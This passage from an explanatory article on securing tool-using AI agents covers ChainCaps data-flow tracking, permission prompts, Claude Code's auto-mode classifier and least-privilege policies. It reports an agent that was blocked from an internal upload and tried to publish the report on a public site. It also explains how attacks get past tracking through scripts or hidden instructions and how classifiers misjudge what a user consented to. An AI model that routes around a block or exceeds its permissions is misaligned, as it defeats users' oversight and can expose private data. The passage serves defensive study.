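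|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

*Without ChainCaps, all five models completed every ordinary task.*

The researchers built the tasks to bring out this kind of failure, so the rates in the second column don't describe everyday use. The protection also depends on manifests, files in which somebody declares each tool's sources, destinations and permitted outputs. In a separate test with manifests written by experts, ChainCaps blocked every attack and the agent completed every ordinary task. ChainCaps blocked 90.9% of attacks with manifests written from a checklist and 27.3% with naive ones, and with the naive ones the agent completed only half of the ordinary tasks. These percentages would fit a test of 11 attacks,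 so the exact values are uncertain, but a bad manifest clearly reduces both safety and usefulness. A malicious server could also declare that its output may go anywhere.

ChainCaps can only track data that passes through it in visible form. Most of the remaining attacks used a shell or a script, or hid instructions in retrieved text. If Jonas's agent runs a script that opens several files and returns one number, ChainCaps may be unable to trace the number to the files it came from.

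Under the rule about context, if the agent opens the salary file by mistake, ChainCaps will block its reply to Anna even if the reply contains only the sales total. ChainCaps raised such false alarms in 45% of a set of difficult ordinary scenarios. Clearing the restrictions between tasks reduced this to 20%. The 96% to 100% in the table may therefore be too high for work that mixes confidential and public data.

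The agent can send the reply if it opens only the sales file. It still has three routes, but it can no longer use any of them to send Anna the salaries, provided the manifests are correct and ChainCaps can trace the data.

Doshi and colleagues propose rules for data flows that would be less rigid than blocking alone. Some flows are always forbidden, some always allowed, some required, and the rest need the user's confirmation. For example, the rules could require their calendar agent to message every participant after a meeting moves, and to ask the user for confirmation only if the message would include private information.

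### How well do people check what they approve?

Jonas could also read each message before the assistant sends it. He knows things no rule contains, for instance, that Anna is leaving for a competitor next week. When a person reviewed Progent's rules, successful attacks fell to zero, so careful approval can work very well.

People often approve an agent's actions without much care. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August they accepted 97%, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove inattention. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do object when a request seems worth reading.

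In a more direct test, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a prepared environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. The drop over a session is harder to explain this way, because the stakes were equally low throughout.

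Anthropic used the study to support replacing most prompts with auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) reviews the agent's calls. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the commands it missed. Anthropic sells the product and designed the comparison. In an earlier Anthropic test, the classifier did worse, missing 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real use. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by mistake. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

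Even a careful reviewer may approve a command without seeing what it will do. Suppose Jonas's assistant asks to run `python total.py`. The prompt shows the script's name but not its contents, which could upload the finance folder. If he allows all Python commands from now on, he also approves every script the agent will write later. Nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have created a standing rule for shell commands, and Anthropic considers many of those rules practically the same as allowing any command.

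The classifier has a similar problem judging what a user has agreed to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had already approved. A user who wrote "Clean up the PR" had asked for a tidier pull request, but had not necessarily given permission to overwrite its history.

An approval is more reliable if it covers one exact action and the host program runs that action unchanged. This works well for a message to Anna, because Jonas can read the recipient and the full text, but badly for a long shell command. With MiniScope, the user approves a whole scope instead, which means fewer questions, but the approval also covers calls that the agent hasn't yet written.

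### Do tight limits make agents less useful?

People use agents for tasks whose steps they can't specify in advance. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* observes that this flexibility makes agents valuable, but also tempts developers to supply many tools and credentials at the start. For example, nobody could have written the right permissions for Alice's to-do list before reading it. An agent limited to what the request literally mentions would have stopped after finding the email.

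A company that blocks too much may end up with agents that have more access than looser limits would have given them, because users who tire of permission prompts may switch them off. Twenty-five percent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Fixed rules can also block combinations of tools that a task needs. The stricter mode that Schneider and colleagues tested blocked 79.2% of possible policy pairs.

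An agent's limits don't have to stay fixed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) argues that useful agents need authority that can change, and that more consequential changes should be harder to make. Progent provides some evidence for this. When its rules could change during a task, agents completed more tasks than with the initial rules alone, and fewer attacks succeeded. Both improved because the updates narrowed permissions far more often than they expanded them.

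A blocked call also doesn't have to end the task. In auto mode, Claude receives the reason for a refusal and can try a safer method. A person takes over after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. In one case at Anthropic, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and the program prompted the user for instructions.

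Another option is to limit each agent to a narrow job. Doshi and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents are hard to secure because nobody can say precisely what they should never do, whereas a calendar agent has a short list of possible harms. When they added rules to their formal model of a calendar agent, no sequence of calls up to the length they checked could leak private data, and the agent could still move meetings and notify participants. With this approach, however, Jonas would need a separate agent for each of his jobs.

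The evidence that limits do little to reduce task performance comes mostly from benchmarks where researchers knew in advance which calls a task needed. Real users also ask for things that no policy author expected, and these tests provide little evidence of how often limits would interfere with such requests. Doshi and colleagues accept that guarantees may reduce what an agent can do, and that some high-stakes work may be unsuitable for agents.
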